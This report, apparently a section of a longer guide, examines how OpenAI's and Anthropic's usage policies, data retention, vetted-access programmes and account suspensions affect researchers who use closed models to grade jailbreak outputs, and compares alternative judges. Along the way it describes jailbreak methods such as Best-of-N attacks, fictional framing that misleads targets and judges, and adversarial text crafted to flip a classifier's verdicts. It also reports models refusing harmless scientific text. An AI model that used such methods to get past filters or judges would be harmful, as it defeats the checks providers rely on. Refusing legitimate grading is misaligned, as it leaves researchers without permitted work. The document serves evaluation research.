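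The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* carries no date, but ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, gives 12 November 2026. Google and Microsoft have their own terms, so the answers below do not settle what a customer may do with Gemini or through Azure. Those terms can also apply to a Claude judge, because Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require customers who use Claude through another company's cloud to follow that company's policies as well as Anthropic's.

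| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Can customers use the model to assess harmful text? | The policy allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" but does not mention harmful text | The policy does not mention it |
| Does the provider forbid testing or bypassing safeguards? | Yes: "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing OpenAI's safeguards | Yes: jailbreaking Claude without authorisation, and circumventing other services' guardrails |
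| Can customers train models on the verdicts? | Not models intended as alternatives to OpenAI's | Not without authorisation |
| Who can grant an exemption? | OpenAI, case by case, for specific partners | Anthropic, by prior authorisation or by contract with some governments |
| How long does the provider keep flagged text? | The usage policy gives no period | Up to two years |
| Who may read it? | The usage policy does not specify | For the most capable models, a small group of approved reviewers |

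### Is grading allowed?

OpenAI comes closest to an answer by listing research, model evaluation and benchmarking as permitted uses. Grading a jailbreak test seems to be allowed, since such a test is a kind of model evaluation. However, the permission appears in the part of the policy about training competing models, so it may mean only that evaluation does not break the training rules. Bans elsewhere in the policy, such as the one on weapons development, still apply.

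Anthropic's terms do not mention evaluating other models. They exempt content moderation, which resembles grading, but only from their rules on surveillance and censorship. Most of the prohibitions name an act, such as creating, distributing, promoting or facilitating something harmful, and a judge that reads the old chemist's story and returns three numbers does none of these.

A few clauses are less clear. Anthropic, for example, forbids customers to "depict or request" sex acts, and a grading prompt repeats the original harmful request word for word. The policy does not distinguish between quoting a request and making one, so it is unclear whether the clause covers a researcher who only quotes the request for grading. The same use-mention problem may cause judges to refuse.

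Google's guide to using Gemini as a content moderator suggests that the company expects some customers to submit harmful text for assessment. However, the guide is not a contract, and moderating website posts differs from grading the output of a deliberate attack.

### Testing safeguards and grading someone else's test

OpenAI's ban on "circumventing our safeguards" covers only OpenAI's own safeguards, so it does not apply to a researcher who jailbreaks an open-weight model and has a GPT model grade the responses.

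The ban on "unsolicited safety testing" is harder to interpret because OpenAI does not define the term. It may mean testing OpenAI's models without an invitation, which would not affect someone who only uses them to grade another model's output. It could also mean using OpenAI's models to test any system without an invitation, which would cover most independent jailbreak research because academics rarely wait for the developer to invite them. The permission for model evaluation favours the narrower reading, but researchers cannot be sure that OpenAI would agree.

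Anthropic forbids customers to bypass Claude's guardrails without its prior authorisation, and gives jailbreaking as an example. Ordinary grading does not fit this description, because it involves asking the judge model to score harmful text rather than produce it.

Another clause, in Anthropic's rules on fraud, forbids "actions or behaviors that circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". It may matter when the target is another company's hosted model. If Claude only grades the responses after the attack is over, it plays no part in the circumvention. But if the attack queries Claude during the run, Claude helps steer it, and Anthropic would have a stronger argument that the clause applies. The clause is less relevant to an open-weight target on the researcher's own machine, because no other company's service is involved.

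Rewording a rubric after a refusal could also look like an attempt to bypass a guardrail. Anthropic evidently accepts some rewording, because in May 2026 it told developers to remove or rephrase the message that triggered a refusal. Encoding the harmful response so that a classifier no longer recognises it would be much harder to defend.

Using an ordinary ChatGPT account for automated grading would probably break OpenAI's consumer terms, even if all the responses were harmless. Those terms prohibit customers from extracting output "automatically or programmatically", which is how a harness collects it.

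### What can happen to the verdicts afterwards?

Both providers restrict the use of a judge's verdicts as training data. OpenAI's more detailed terms bar customers from using its models to produce labels, scores or rankings for training a model intended as an alternative to OpenAI's models or services. Customers also may not use OpenAI's models to select or filter the training data for such a model. These rules apply even if another organisation trains the model, or if the customer originally collected the verdicts for an evaluation.

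The K2 Team had GPT-5.6 Terra grade the team's own models. OpenAI's current policy allows this kind of evaluation, but a team that later used the same verdicts to choose training examples for its next model could break the policy.

The rule may also affect fine-tuned classifiers. Souly and colleagues trained theirs on verdicts from GPT-4o-mini in 2024. It is unclear whether a team could do the same under the current policy, because that depends on what counts as an alternative to an OpenAI service. A small classifier can't replace a chatbot, but it is meant to replace a paid judge model, and OpenAI also offers moderation tools.

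Anthropic's rule is broader. Customers need its authorisation to train any AI model on Claude's output, even one that wouldn't compete with Claude. A classifier trained on Claude's verdicts would therefore need authorisation. Neither rule affects a team that only reports an attack success rate, but a team that publishes its verdicts may want to tell readers about the restrictions.

### Who can grant an exemption?

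OpenAI can make exceptions for specific partners. It considers the partner's identity, planned use, safeguards and commitments. An exception covers only the approved use and may require written terms. The policy's one example concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement, and the policy gives no procedure for academics who want to test or grade models.

Anthropic bans jailbreaking Claude except by customers with prior authorisation, but its policy does not explain how to get that authorisation. Anthropic may also adapt its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers. OpenAI requires its own review and approval for any national security use. A public institute that grades responses about biological weapons might need this approval, depending on whether OpenAI regards the test as national security work or as ordinary model evaluation.

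The vetted-access programmes for biology and security relax some of the filters for approved customers but leave the usage policy in force. A researcher may therefore get through the filters and still not know whether the policy permits the work.

### How long does the text stay with the provider?

Anthropic normally deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* If its classifiers flag text as violating the usage policy, it can keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. It can also keep data longer where the law requires.

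A test full of jailbroken responses could easily trigger such flags. Anthropic states in its usage policy that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". But the longer retention period depends on a classifier's flag, so Anthropic may keep a response for two years without deciding that the researcher did anything wrong. This matters most to developers who grade an unreleased model, because another AI company holds samples of that model's worst output.

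In June 2026, Anthropic overrode customers' zero-retention agreements for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) sets a 30-day retention period. By default, no employee can read the retained text, but a small group of approved reviewers can gain access in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags the text for potential harm. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

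Anthropic says it made this change because some attacks, such as Best-of-N, are visible only across many requests. A judge that grades a Best-of-N attack receives the same harmful request hundreds of times, each time with a new response. Grading could therefore look like an attack to a system that checks for patterns across requests.

Customers objected to the retention rule, and Anthropic partly reversed it less than three months later. In *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026), Anthropic restored zero retention for eligible customers until a new system is ready. The new system will store the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls, and the customer's own staff will do any human review by default. But as of November 2026, Anthropic's terms still allowed it to keep and review text sent to Covered Models, regardless of any other agreement with the customer. Researchers who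 need confidentiality should therefore get written confirmation that they are eligible for zero retention.

OpenAI's usage policy mentions monitoring with "privacy safeguards" but gives no retention period. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing the month before Anthropic dropped the requirement. The system is meant to monitor use of OpenAI's frontier models without keeping customers' prompts and outputs.

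### Weapons and biology

OpenAI forbids using its services for "weapons development, procurement, or use". Anthropic's longer list of prohibited uses includes designing, producing and testing weapons, and modifying a biological or chemical agent to make it more lethal or easier to spread. Scoring a response does not obviously fall under any of these. This is less clear if the judge has to assess whether the instructions would work, because a judge that corrects an error in a synthesis route has contributed to the design.

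OpenAI runs a vetted-access programme for the life sciences. Customers request an application through their account representative, and OpenAI reviews each applicant's biosafety and security controls and intended use. Approved customers get more detailed answers on subjects with both beneficial and harmful uses, but OpenAI still blocks output associated with weaponisation.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and development. All safeguards outside the life sciences stay in place. Anthropic set up the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September 2026, when only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

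Neither company mentions grading in its description of these programmes. The programmes may help when a judge refuses harmless scientific text, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the COVID-19 passages. They would probably help little with a jailbreak test about biological weapons, because OpenAI keeps its block on weaponisation and Anthropic designed its programme for ordinary scientific work.

### Cyber attacks

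Both providers forbid customers to use their models to break into other people's systems. Anthropic added its section on this in 2025 because models' growing ability to act on their own had made malware and large-scale attacks a greater concern. The current section makes an exception for security research on systems that the customer owns or has permission to test. A researcher who jailbreaks an open-weight model on a private machine might claim this exception, since the target is the researcher's own. But the exception applies only to the rules on computer systems, and grading attack code is not clearly a test of any system.

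The most detailed vetted-access programme is for security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers. Anthropic introduced them on 6 October 2026 and added Opus 5.5 to the programme the same day.

| Tier | Examples of the work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
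| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations only, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure | Organisations only, for up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

None of the tiers mentions grading, but judging whether a piece of malware would work is close to malware analysis, which Defense Access covers. "Red teaming" in the programme means attacking computer systems with permission, so a team that attacks language models does not automatically belong in the tier of that name.

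By default, approval covers only security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, along with independent bug hunting. Grading the output of another company's model doesn't fit this description well. An evaluation firm working for a client needs separate approval. Usually, the firm's own staff run the model and give the client only finished work they have reviewed, never the model's raw output. The firm could presumably report a success rate but not hand over the judge's unedited explanations.

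Individual applicants also need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access no longer allows API keys, the fixed passwords that most harnesses use to connect to a model. Enrolled customers must normally let Anthropic keep their data, and people may review text that automated systems flag. Organisations with a data-retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can take part without retention.

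Anthropic warns that its safeguards still block some permitted work, even for approved customers. It also prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent" in every tier. Many harmful requests in jailbreak tests openly state malicious intent, and the grading prompt repeats those requests. Anthropic does not explain whether the prohibition applies when the intent is only quoted.

### Child sexual abuse material

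OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid any use that creates or supports sexual content about children, and neither lists an exception for research. OpenAI's ban covers the material "whether or not any portion is AI generated". Anthropic's ban includes fiction and role-play, so it still applies to a response when the jailbreak hides the request in a story. Anthropic also treats everyone under 18 as a minor, regardless of local law.

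OpenAI also reports apparent child sexual abuse material, and other conduct connected with such abuse, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation. Anthropic reports to "relevant authorities" when it detects such material, activity that helps to produce or spread it, or a child at imminent risk. Neither company commits in its policy to asking the customer for an explanation first. A researcher who submits a response containing such material for grading could therefore be reported, even if the response came from a controlled test.

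An exemption from a provider's terms would change only the agreement between the provider and the researcher. It would not make it lawful to possess or send material that the criminal law forbids. OpenAI states that its rules are no substitute for legal requirements, and Anthropic forbids any use that breaks the law where the customer is.

The legal question also arises before any grading. If the target model complies, the material is already on the researcher's machine, and grading it there instead of sending it to a closed judge would not make possession lawful. Neither policy covers what a researcher may lawfully hold or transmit, which may depend on the country and on whether the material is text or images. Researchers therefore need legal advice before they send a target model the first request of this kind, even if they have a signed agreement with the judge's provider.

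### Why the rules are so broad

Providers have good reasons to forbid more than the harm they want to prevent. They cannot verify a customer's intent from the text of a request, so a written exception for grading would give an excuse to someone who wants to improve a weapon. The documents that Anthropic requires for its security programme show how much work it takes to verify an applicant. Even then, Anthropic warns in the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* that it may reject organisations because others could divert the capabilities or force those organisations to hand over access.

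Misuse is a plausible danger, though outsiders have few ways to measure it. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, Anthropic claimed in 2026 to have found cases in which its systems could have been used to develop biological weapons, and the claim met some scepticism. Providers also have legal reasons for caution, since a company that knowingly processed illegal material for a customer could become liable itself. OpenAI justifies its training rules separately, arguing that a model trained on another model's output can acquire that model's capabilities without its safeguards.

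These reasons are weaker when a judge only labels text that the customer already has. The rules and safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for research because it passed their requests to another model. By September, Anthropic had cut interventions on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine by 85%. Independent evaluations are valuable partly because the developers did not commission them. Even with better filters, a ban on "unsolicited" testing could give a company a say over who examines its models.

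Providers could remove much of the uncertainty by adding a clause that lets customers classify text they already hold, as long as they don't ask the model to correct or extend it. Providers would still need their filters, but honest researchers would know that their work did not break the policy.

### The text and its enforcement

A researcher with a good argument about the terms' wording may still lose access, because neither provider has to prove a violation first. Anthropic can warn a customer it suspects of a violation, or slow, suspend or end the customer's access. OpenAI can withhold access if it "reasonably" believes this is necessary to protect its service or other people, though customers can appeal. According to ConductAtlas's machine-generated summary of Anthropic's June 2025 commercial terms, Anthropic can also suspend API access over a security or compliance issue without being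 liable for the consequences.

A provider does not necessarily enforce a prohibition in every case. A harness may submit thousands of harmful responses without any reaction, but this does not mean the provider allows it, and the provider may act later on text it has kept. Anthropic forbids customers to use another account to get around a ban, so a banned researcher who opened a second account to continue a test would clearly have broken the rules, even if the original grading was arguably allowed.

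## What happens to red-teamers whose accounts are flagged?

Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Those who test language models often need an account with the company that provides the judge, and that company can restrict the account when its monitoring software flags the text. OpenAI tells users that its safety notices come from automated systems and that a notice alone does not mean it has found a violation. But a customer can lose the account after repeated flags, and sometimes everyone who shares it loses access too.

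### From a flag to a lost account

The table sets out the steps that OpenAI and Anthropic describe for API customers.

| | OpenAI's checks on GPT-5 | OpenAI's checks for hacking | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leads to action | Repeated high-risk requests | Suspicious activity above a threshold | Apparent violations above a threshold |
| What the customer notices first | An error and a warning email | An error | A warning |
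| Who can lose access | One identified user or the whole organisation | One identified user or the whole organisation | The whole organisation |
| Way back | An appeal, but OpenAI cannot currently unblock a single identified user | Access apparently returns after seven days, or sooner through support | A request for review |

OpenAI stops an organisation's access to GPT-5 if high-risk requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. A team that grades a few hundred responses in an afternoon would probably finish before the deadline, but a team that tests new models every week could lose access if it ignores OpenAI's first email. OpenAI's description of these checks includes no exception for grading.

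OpenAI says its temporary suspension emails include a link for appeals, and its permanent closure notices give the reason and any next steps. Anthropic asks customers who think a warning was a mistake to email the details.

### Can one researcher cost a laboratory its access?

One researcher's flagged requests can affect colleagues if the laboratory shares an account. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the entire account, so it counts one researcher's grading runs together with everything colleagues submit. In its checks for hacking, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the entire organisation if the customer has not labelled its users. If it has, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review.

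A *safety identifier* is a code that the customer attaches to each request to show which user it came from, without giving a name. OpenAI recommends these codes partly because they reduce the chance that one user's misuse disrupts access for everyone else. Anthropic and Meta also accept them, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*.

Companies whose apps have many users probably benefit most from giving each user a code. A laboratory could do the same for its researchers, but this would only partly protect it, because OpenAI still warns that repeated violations can end access for the whole organisation. OpenAI also expects customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so a laboratory that gave a blocked researcher a new code would be evading the block.

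A customer posted one of OpenAI's termination emails in *OpenAI API - Access Terminated*, a 2024 thread on the company's forum. OpenAI wrote that "you or a member of your organization" had violated its policies and that it was halting the organisation's access immediately. The customer claimed not to have used the API for months and had also lost access to ChatGPT. A laboratory could not tell from such an email whose work had led to the termination.

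### The laboratory that OpenAI banned

In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had created or reused collections of harmful prompts to test language models. One of them, a doctoral student in the United States, said OpenAI had banned the laboratory's API access after flagging it for violating the terms of use. The researchers attribute the ban to the laboratory's red-teaming study, which had to generate and evaluate harmful content. They write that the laboratory lost access "while conducting" the evaluation, so the ban may have interrupted the work.

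This is a single report, and the researchers paraphrase the student instead of quoting them. They do not say when the ban happened, how long it lasted, or whether the laboratory appealed, and they include no response from OpenAI. The explanation presumably comes from the student, who may not have known what OpenAI's systems had detected.

The account of the ban also does not show whether grading caused it. In a red-teaming study, a closed model can write the attacks, be their target, or judge the responses. Several people in the interview study described using one model to attack another. If the laboratory used OpenAI's models in more than one of these roles, any of them could have led to the flag. Attacking a model is more clearly against OpenAI's rules than grading is, so the ban is weak evidence that grading alone puts an account at risk.

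One case among 22 people also can't show how often red-teamers are suspended. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues do not report whether the other 21 had ever faced a suspension, or how many of them used closed models. They invited people based on how often each person's work had been downloaded or cited, so someone who lost access early and never published would not have been invited. Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students, and only three worked in industry.

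### Other suspensions

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, which suggests that many red-teamers broke its rules without losing their accounts.

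In the one case they describe, Reid Southen, an artist and a co-author, tested whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account.

The best-known case since then involves Pliny, who publishes jailbreaks under that name. According to Coinlive's *OpenAI Banned Then Unbanned AI Hacker Pliny*, OpenAI closed his account on 1 April 2025, citing "violent activity" and "weapons creation". Pliny wrote that he was messaging someone at OpenAI about it, and he had the account back by the end of the day. Coinlive relied on screenshots he had posted.

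In 2026, five researchers told the news site TechCrunch that they had lost their places in OpenAI's vetted-access programme for security work. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that OpenAI blamed a technical error. OpenAI told one of the five that "this was an issue on our end". If so, approved researchers can lose access by accident, and the case is not evidence that OpenAI punished them for their work.

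Ordinary customers also report suspensions, and their complaints suggest how appeals work. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a software developer in Kazakhstan wrote that OpenAI had closed his organisation's account on 30 March 2026 without naming the policy he had broken. OpenAI rejected his appeal within a day and ruled out further appeals. Another developer, in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, described receiving a warning about hacking. The reply to his appeal did not identify the prompt or the rule, so he did not know what to avoid in future.

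Some suspensions are mistakes. A reply in another forum thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, mentions a mass suspension on 5 July 2026 that OpenAI later reported as resolved. Customers whose accounts were still closed after the fix probably needed an individual review.

These forum posts are unverified, and a customer who broke the rules has a reason to leave that out. The posts come from developers, not red-teamers, but a red-teamer who received an equally vague reply would have trouble showing that the flagged text came from a controlled test. Pliny's quick return suggests that a large following and a contact inside the company may help more than the normal appeals process, though there are too few cases to establish this.

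None of these cases clearly involves someone who lost an account for grading alone. This may mean that it rarely happens, or that researchers seldom publish the details when it does.

### The proposal for a safe harbour

A *safe harbour* is a company's commitment not to act against researchers who test its system in good faith and follow agreed rules. Some companies have offered this to security researchers for years, often alongside a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Longpre and colleagues wanted AI companies to extend the protection to testing for any behaviour their usage policies forbid, including jailbreaks and hate speech.

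They reviewed the policies of seven developers as of early 2024.

| Company | Legal safe harbour | Describes how it enforces its policy | Explains a block to the user | Has an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and academic safety research, with some ambiguity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | In general terms | No |
| Anthropic | Security only, at its discretion | Yes | No | No |
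| Inflection | None | No | In general terms | Yes |
| Meta | Security only, at its discretion | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Partial: allows attacks on its API if researchers report harmful output | No | No | No |

The first of the proposal's two parts is a *legal* safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue. Longpre and colleagues had two American laws in mind, one on unauthorised access to computers and one on getting around technical protection for copyrighted work. The promise would cover only researchers who follow disclosure rules, which normally require them to report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for a set period, usually 90 days. Whether someone had acted in good faith would depend on an outside standard, whereas Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question.

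A company's promise cannot protect anyone from criminal prosecution, so Longpre and colleagues asked governments for guidance on tests that might produce illegal content. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. A similar policy for AI would also have to come from the government.

In a *technical* safe harbour, the company promises to make all reasonable efforts not to suspend or restrict such researchers, and to reinstate any it has penalised by mistake. For someone who only grades responses, this matters more than protection from lawsuits, because a provider can close an account far more easily than it can sue.

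However, the suggested wording might not cover grading. It protects "good faith research into our systems", and a researcher who has a GPT model grade responses from Llama is studying Llama, not GPT. The disclosure rules also fit grading poorly, because the flaw is in another company's model and the judge's provider has nothing to fix. A company that wanted to protect researchers who use its models as graders would have to say so explicitly.

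### What has changed since 2024

In late January 2024, after reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". But its current usage policy bans "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher relying on the 2024 promise today would need to ask OpenAI how it applies alongside the ban. OpenAI still invites good-faith researchers to look for vulnerabilities, but the invitation is too general to establish which safety tests the company permits.

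In 2024, Longpre and colleagues did not find a way for organisations to contest a restriction by Anthropic. Now, when Anthropic puts an organisation on hold, its members can ask the company's Safeguards team to review the case. This is part of what the proposal called for, but Longpre and colleagues wanted an independent reviewer if possible, and Anthropic reviews its own decision.

The vetted-access programmes for security and biology also resemble a technical safe harbour, but they cover fewer subjects and the provider chooses who gets in.

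Others have continued to press for a broader commitment. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies implicitly threaten to ban independent researchers who expose flaws in their systems. They pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research.

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations can adopt this standard text to authorise tests of their AI systems and give the testers legal protection. CyberScoop reported that HackerOne wants it to cover AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as conventional security flaws. It protects a researcher only if the company whose system they are testing has adopted it. Like the 2024 proposal, it is for people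 who test a system, so it may not help those who use one as a judge.

### Could malicious users hide behind a safe harbour?

Someone who wants help with a weapon could claim to be a red-teamer, and a company that had promised not to suspend red-teamers might hesitate to act. Longpre and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell malicious users from red-teamers. Under the legal safe harbour they propose, protection would depend on what people do, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who used a model's output to cause harm, or kept a flaw secret to exploit it, would have no protection. HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research similarly excludes research done for extortion.

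This answer is convincing for lawsuits but weaker for accounts, because a malicious user may already have the instructions by the time anyone reviews the conduct. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities, non-profit organisations or a public research body could decide in advance which researchers get access. Each institution would be responsible for any misuse under its API keys. As a precedent, they cite the University of Michigan, which acted as the intermediary for researchers who wanted data from Meta.

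They also outline how a company could handle a flag on a researcher's account:

1. Before the work starts, the researcher registers the API key, the institution, the investigators, the sensitive topics and the timetable.
2. When the company's systems flag an account, the company looks for a registration. If there is none, it can suspend the account.
3. If there is one, the company checks whether it recognises the institution, whether the flagged activity matches the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules.
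4. If the company is still worried, it can suspend the account, but it contacts the researcher's supervisor or institution and explains why.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and with a time limit such as 30 days.

This procedure would suit grading well, even though the proposed commitments do not mention it. A registration could state that a particular key will submit several thousand harmful responses about chemical weapons in March, and the company could compare the flagged traffic with that plan. Grading is also less risky than an attack, since the researcher already has the harmful text.

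The proposal's drawback is that it favours people with institutions behind them. The 22 people in the interview study included a high-school student in China and an undergraduate in India. Southen is an artist, and Pliny works under a pseudonym. A system run through universities might have excluded some of them, and Longpre and colleagues warn that companies could choose only a few partners or leave out their critics. The procedure also cannot catch a malicious person who works at a recognised institution and writes a plausible plan. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal needs more work on counterarguments and more evidence about its effect on misuse.

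### Does fear of suspension change the research?

Longpre and colleagues believe that the risk of losing an account discourages some red-teaming. In informal discussions, they and their colleagues described researchers who waited to see what happened to others before starting similar work. Some also had an incentive to choose milder subjects, such as text instead of more disturbing images, or to share their results only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues think Meta's Llama models are popular among red-teamers partly because researchers can run them on their own machines, without an account that someone could close.

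These are impressions rather than measurements, and the authors describe their sample as skewed because it excludes people who decided against safety research. This could hide the strongest effects. But people who had trouble with a provider may have been more willing to join a campaign for safe harbours, which would make the problem seem more common than it is. Llama's popularity does not show how much fear matters, because Llama is also free to download and lets researchers see inside the model.

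The authors also cite a 2023 report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying the social network X because they feared a lawsuit from its owner, Elon Musk. This makes a similar effect in AI research plausible, but a lawsuit is a much more serious threat than a closed account. Red-teamers can also switch to models they run on their own machines, an option that researchers studying X didn't have.

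The people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed mostly gave reasons other than fear of suspension for their choices. They picked datasets because few others existed at the time or because earlier papers had used them. One concentrated on illegal activities because he considered them more serious than fake news about celebrities. They used automated judges because they had too many responses for people to read, and they complained mainly about the judges' cost and inconsistent scores. However, the interviewers did not set out to measure fear of suspension, and it is less likely to have stopped people who have published red-teaming work.

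*A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary judges partly because of account suspensions, which is the most direct evidence that suspensions affect the choice of judge. Other teams, such as the K2 Team, which used a closed OpenAI judge, have accepted the risk or do not consider it serious. It's unclear how many other researchers have avoided proprietary judges because of suspensions without mentioning the reason.

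## What can an evaluator do about it?

An evaluator whose judge refuses can replace the judge, add a second one, have people grade the items it refused, change the rubric, or ask the provider for permission in advance. Each remedy solves part of the problem, and most add a cost or a new source of error. These remedies exclude disguising harmful text to get it past a filter, which would probably break the provider's terms and would change the text the judge is supposed to grade.

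| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs or leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight judge on the evaluator's own machine | Provider blocks and the risk to an account | Needs hardware; the model may still refuse or misjudge |
| A fine-tuned classifier | The same, and it normally returns only a label | Fixed definitions of harm; accuracy varies between tests |
| A second judge on every item | Mixed standards within one score | Doubles the grading; both judges may miss the same harm |
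| Human grading of refused items | The missing verdicts themselves | Money, expertise and exposure to disturbing text |
| A better rubric | Perhaps some softened verdicts and some refusals | Needs testing; a filter may react to the text regardless |
| Permission from the provider | Doubt about the terms, and perhaps the risk to an account | Takes time; the judge may refuse as often as before |

### Before the full test

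A useful trial includes items from the most sensitive subjects in the real test, as far as the provider's terms allow, because harmless text will not show how often a judge refuses. Biskupski and Kleber first checked whether 37 models could produce the required format, using 15 inoffensive items about brand reputation. The three OpenAI models that they later had to drop passed this check, and the filters became a problem only with the harmful items. The harness also has to count refusals separately, as Menezes and colleagues now do for each model.

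The evaluator can also send the judge fewer items, because a simple program can often recognise a plain refusal. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of Best-of-N attacks, used a program that looked for refusal phrases only at the start of a response. The study applied it to four open-weight models with a defence that made them assess each request before answering. Of the responses the program flagged, the study's judge counted at most 0.57% as successful attacks for each model, so screening them out would have discarded few harmful answers.

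The list of phrases has to be accurate if the program decides the score. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, the list contained only straight apostrophes, so the program missed at least 80 refusals written with curly ones and counted them as successful attacks. These errors would matter less if the program only screened responses, because the missed refusals would go on to the judge. Screening reduces the number of missing verdicts for safe responses, but not for harmful ones that the judge refuses to grade.

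### Judges without a provider's filter

Biskupski and Kleber conclude that services with content filters are unsuitable for grading harmful text. They suggest using open-weight models with at least 32 billion parameters instead, or the smaller Qwen2.5 14B. GPT-4o still had their best result, an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). But their data included only 34 jailbreak items, and one person labelled all of it. Llama 3.3, one of the large open-weight models, refused most noticeably.

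Smaller judges can misgrade responses even when they don't refuse to grade them. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) tested local judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that they labelled compliant responses as evasive. Such a judge could agree with a much stronger one on nearly 80% of the responses and still understate jailbreak success by a factor of more than 20.

These two results are compatible when most responses are safe. Suppose the stronger judge labels 21 of 100 responses harmful, and the small judge labels only one of those 21 harmful and agrees that the other 79 are safe. The judges agree on 80 responses, but the jailbreak's success rate is 21% by the stronger judge's labels and 1% by the small judge's.

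Fictional and past-tense framing made the error more likely when the small judges answered in a single word, so a disguise like the old chemist's story could mislead the judge as well as the target model. The paper offers a free check based on counts. In a simple version, an evaluator could count how often the judge uses each label and investigate further if the compliance label almost never appears.

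Harmless framing reversed 57% to 100% of the correct verdicts by Gao's prompted judges, but at most 6.7% of those by HarmBench's fine-tuned classifier. However, an attack that used the classifier's published weights to search for misleading text reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts. Ordinary responses are unlikely to contain such text, so this is mainly a concern when someone has a reason to make harmful responses look safe.

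Evaluators have had mixed results with Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) used it as the main judge, with a rubric that asked whether a response meaningfully complied with the attacker's request, and three people checked a subset of its labels. *Systematic Evaluation* also ran it but found its output unusable, without explaining why.

The required answer format may have caused the trouble, since Llama Guard is designed to answer "safe" or "unsafe", while the study's main judge used four labels. But even when Biskupski and Kleber adapted their prompt to Llama Guard's own labels, the model only partly followed their custom criteria.

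### A local judge in a seven-model study

*Systematic Evaluation* avoided provider blocks completely, but its score was still uncertain. The researchers sent 250 attack prompts to each of seven open-weight models and had their local judge, Phi-4, label each response as harmful, partial (some harmful content, but incomplete or with heavy caveats), a refusal, or confused. They counted both "harmful" and "partial" as successful attacks. For comparison, they also used the program that looked for refusal phrases.

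| What counts as a success | Rate across all models | Model that looks easiest to break |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 answers "harmful" or "partial" | 29.1% | Mistral-7B (62.0%) |
| Phi-4 answers "harmful" | 2.6% | Mistral-7B (8.8%) |
| The response has no refusal phrase and at least 50 characters | 27.0% | Llama-3.1-8B (40.8%) |

The overall rate changes elevenfold depending on how "partial" is treated, and the researchers chose their rule after seeing Phi-4's results. They had not validated either method against human labels. In an early check, a non-expert found much less harm than Phi-4 did. The researchers therefore call their main result provisional.

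The design has other weaknesses. Phi-4 was also one of the seven target models, so it graded its own responses. It was given only the first 500 characters of each response, because the researchers had not stored the rest, so it could have missed instructions that came after a long disclaimer. The paper also does not report how often Phi-4 refused to grade. Since "refusal" was one of the labels for the target's behaviour, a reader cannot tell whether any of Phi-4's own refusals were recorded as refusals by the target.

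The researchers could have avoided most of these problems with little effort by storing the full responses, fixing the success rule in advance and using a judge that was not also a target. Having people label a sample would have taken more work, but without those labels, we don't know how accurate the local judge is when it fills in the missing verdicts.

### A second judge on every item

When a second judge grades only the items the first judge refused, the score mixes two standards. If the second judge grades every item, the evaluator gets a separate score from each judge and can see how much they disagree on the items both graded. This requires a second full set of grading calls.

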